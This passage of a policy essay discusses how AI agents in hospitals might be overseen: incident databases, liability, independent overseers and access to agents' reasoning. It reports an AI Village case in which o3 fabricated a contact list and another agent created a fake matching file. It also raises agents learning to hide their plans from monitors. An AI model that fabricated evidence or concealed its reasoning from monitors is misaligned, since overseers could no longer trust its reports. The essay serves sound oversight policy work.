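Shared incident data would help small overseers learn about failures that each of them rarely sees. If a failure happens once a year at each of 50 hospitals, each hospital may dismiss it as a fluke, but a shared database would show 50 cases a year. Reid and colleagues note that existing public databases mostly contain dramatic failures that have already become public, while companies don't disclose smaller ones, to protect their reputations. Passi and Singh advise organizations to decide in advance what counts as an incident, and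 to include unauthorized use of a tool even when no data leaks.

Hospitals will hesitate to report mistakes that patients could use against them in court. Aviation has dealt with this by offering confidentiality and some protection from penalties to pilots who report their own errors. Giving hospitals the same protection would encourage them to report, but it would also make it harder for an injured patient to prove what went wrong. The database of reports would need good security, since a list of actions that got past overseers would be useful to attackers.

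It may also be hard to determine who is responsible when overseers disagree. Suppose the hospital's small overseer flags a drug order, the frontier overseer clears it and the order harms a patient. The small overseer's supplier will point to its warning, and the frontier developer may reply that the hospital's policy was unclear. EU law doesn't make this much easier. Providers have to report a serious incident only when they can establish a causal link to their system, which *Regulating AI Agents* predicts will be difficult when a model, its tools and the hospital's settings together cause the harm. Enforcement could also be divided, because the EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models while national authorities supervise most high-risk systems that other companies build on them.

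Reid and colleagues suggest assigning responsibility to particular roles in advance, so that nobody has to find a single decisive mistake after something goes wrong. The hospital could make one person responsible for every warning that a higher tier overrules. Passi and Singh would add that this person needs the time, training and authority to stop an agent, because otherwise the hospital has only decided who will be blamed.

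Alternatively, the stricter verdict could stand until a person decides. In the earlier example, the small overseer escalates 600 actions an hour and the frontier overseer clears more than 570 of them. At thirty seconds each, five people working without a break could review all 600. The hospital could afford that, but nearly all the cases would be harmless, which encourages approval fatigue.

### Requiring a different model or a different company

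Governments could also try to influence which outcome occurs, most directly by requiring every overseer to come from a different model family than the agent it checks. Anderson recommends this practice after studying the incidents of 2026. Reid and colleagues list varied models as a possible control, especially where one model checks another's work, but make no policy recommendations. Under such a requirement, the hospital would have to pay a second supplier, let it see patient records and perhaps accept a less capable overseer.

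Reid and colleagues also describe a case in which using different models didn't prevent a shared error. In the AI Village, a public experiment with agents from several companies, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked an agent running Claude Sonnet to look it up, that agent created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them that it didn't exist. A hospital's overseers could make a similar error, even if they ran on different models, if they all trusted the same faulty patient file.

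The strongest objection is that the rule might not bring in any new suppliers. If half of hospitals run Anthropic's agents with Anthropic's overseer and half run OpenAI's agents with OpenAI's overseer, each group could comply by switching to the other company's overseer. The concentration index for overseers would stay at 5,000. Developers would no longer check their own agents, which has some value, but two companies would still do all the checking.

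A law could instead prevent any company from being the only one to check the agents it sells. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* supports the general idea, calling for supervisors to have separate authority. Many organizations already bar the person who starts an important transaction from approving it, and Reid and colleagues suggest extending such practices to agents. Accounting offers a legal precedent. After the Enron scandal, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling certain services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect the auditors.

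A strict ban on built-in overseers might leave hospitals with a poorly informed overseer in place of a well-informed one, because they could lose the developer's inside knowledge of its own model. Hospitals would lose less if they kept the built-in overseer and added an outside one that could also block actions, but they would have to pay for both and handle more false alarms.

The most serious weakness is that an independent overseer can still run on a model from the agent's developer, as Watcher can. A law would therefore have to require separate models as well as separate companies, and keep the overseer's seller from depending on the developer for business.

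### Access to reasoning

Outside companies would oversee agents better if they could see more of what the agents write while working. Passi and Singh want organizations to demand access to the relevant logs, and the right to an independent assessment, before they adopt an agent. An organization that waits until something has gone wrong depends on the supplier's goodwill for both. *Regulating AI Agents* finds a similar problem in EU law. Companies that build systems on someone else's model have to make oversight possible, but the model's developer doesn't have to tell them enough to do it well. Neither source goes as far as proposing a rule that would give outside overseers an agent's full reasoning.

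Disclosing the agents' reasoning would put developers at a disadvantage, because competitors could use it to train their own models. The reasoning may also contain patients' data. A developer could limit both risks by letting outside overseers run on its servers, read everything there and send out only their verdicts. The overseers would then depend on the developer to keep them running and show them accurate records, even though they were checking its agents.

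A deeper objection is that wider use of agents' reasoning for oversight could make that reasoning less informative. Reid and colleagues share the concern that agents trained on monitors' scores may learn to hide their plans. If customers buy fewer agents whose reasoning triggers alarms, developers have a commercial reason to train on those scores anyway. Passi and Singh caution that a model's written reasoning can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Access to reasoning should therefore come with a ban on training agents on outside overseers' verdicts, and hospitals should still insist on an accurate record of what their agents did.

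### Bundling and public funding

Companies that sell overseers separately would be the most likely to support limits on bundling. The European Commission tried a similar policy in 2004, when it ordered Microsoft to offer a version of Windows without its media player. Microsoft charged the same price for both versions, and very few people bought the one without the player. A law that only required developers to offer agents without an overseer would probably fail in the same way.

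The strongest objection to a stricter ban is that built-in overseers protect people who would otherwise have no overseer. Many Claude Code users already turn off permission checks, and they would probably go without an overseer if they had to choose and pay for one.

Lawmakers could avoid this by allowing bundling but requiring developers to let a rival's overseer block actions on the same terms as their own. The hospital could then keep the free overseer, replace it or add a second. This wouldn't make independent overseers cheaper, but it would stop a developer from excluding them. Developers would have to build and secure a connection that outsiders could use, and each connection would give attackers another possible way in.

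Public funding could make overseers cheaper, especially for small hospitals and research groups. A government could pay for open overseers that any hospital could run on its own machines. Reid and colleagues make a similar argument about agent identity, a service that would benefit everyone but that no single company has a good reason to provide. Training a small overseer costs far less than training a frontier model. Maintaining it would cost more than training it, because someone would have to keep collecting new attacks and retest the overseer whenever agents change.

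The best argument against the policy is that if the free overseer were good, nearly every hospital might use it and miss the same attacks. Attackers could also download it and test attacks privately until one got through. Funding several overseers with different base models and separate training data would reduce this risk but cost more.

A government with less money could instead pay for a confidential test set of confirmed harmful actions by AI agents. Experts would have to label the cases and replace any that became known. A small supplier could then prove that its overseer was as good as a large developer's. A regulator could use the same cases to check whether two overseers a hospital had bought separately missed the same actions.
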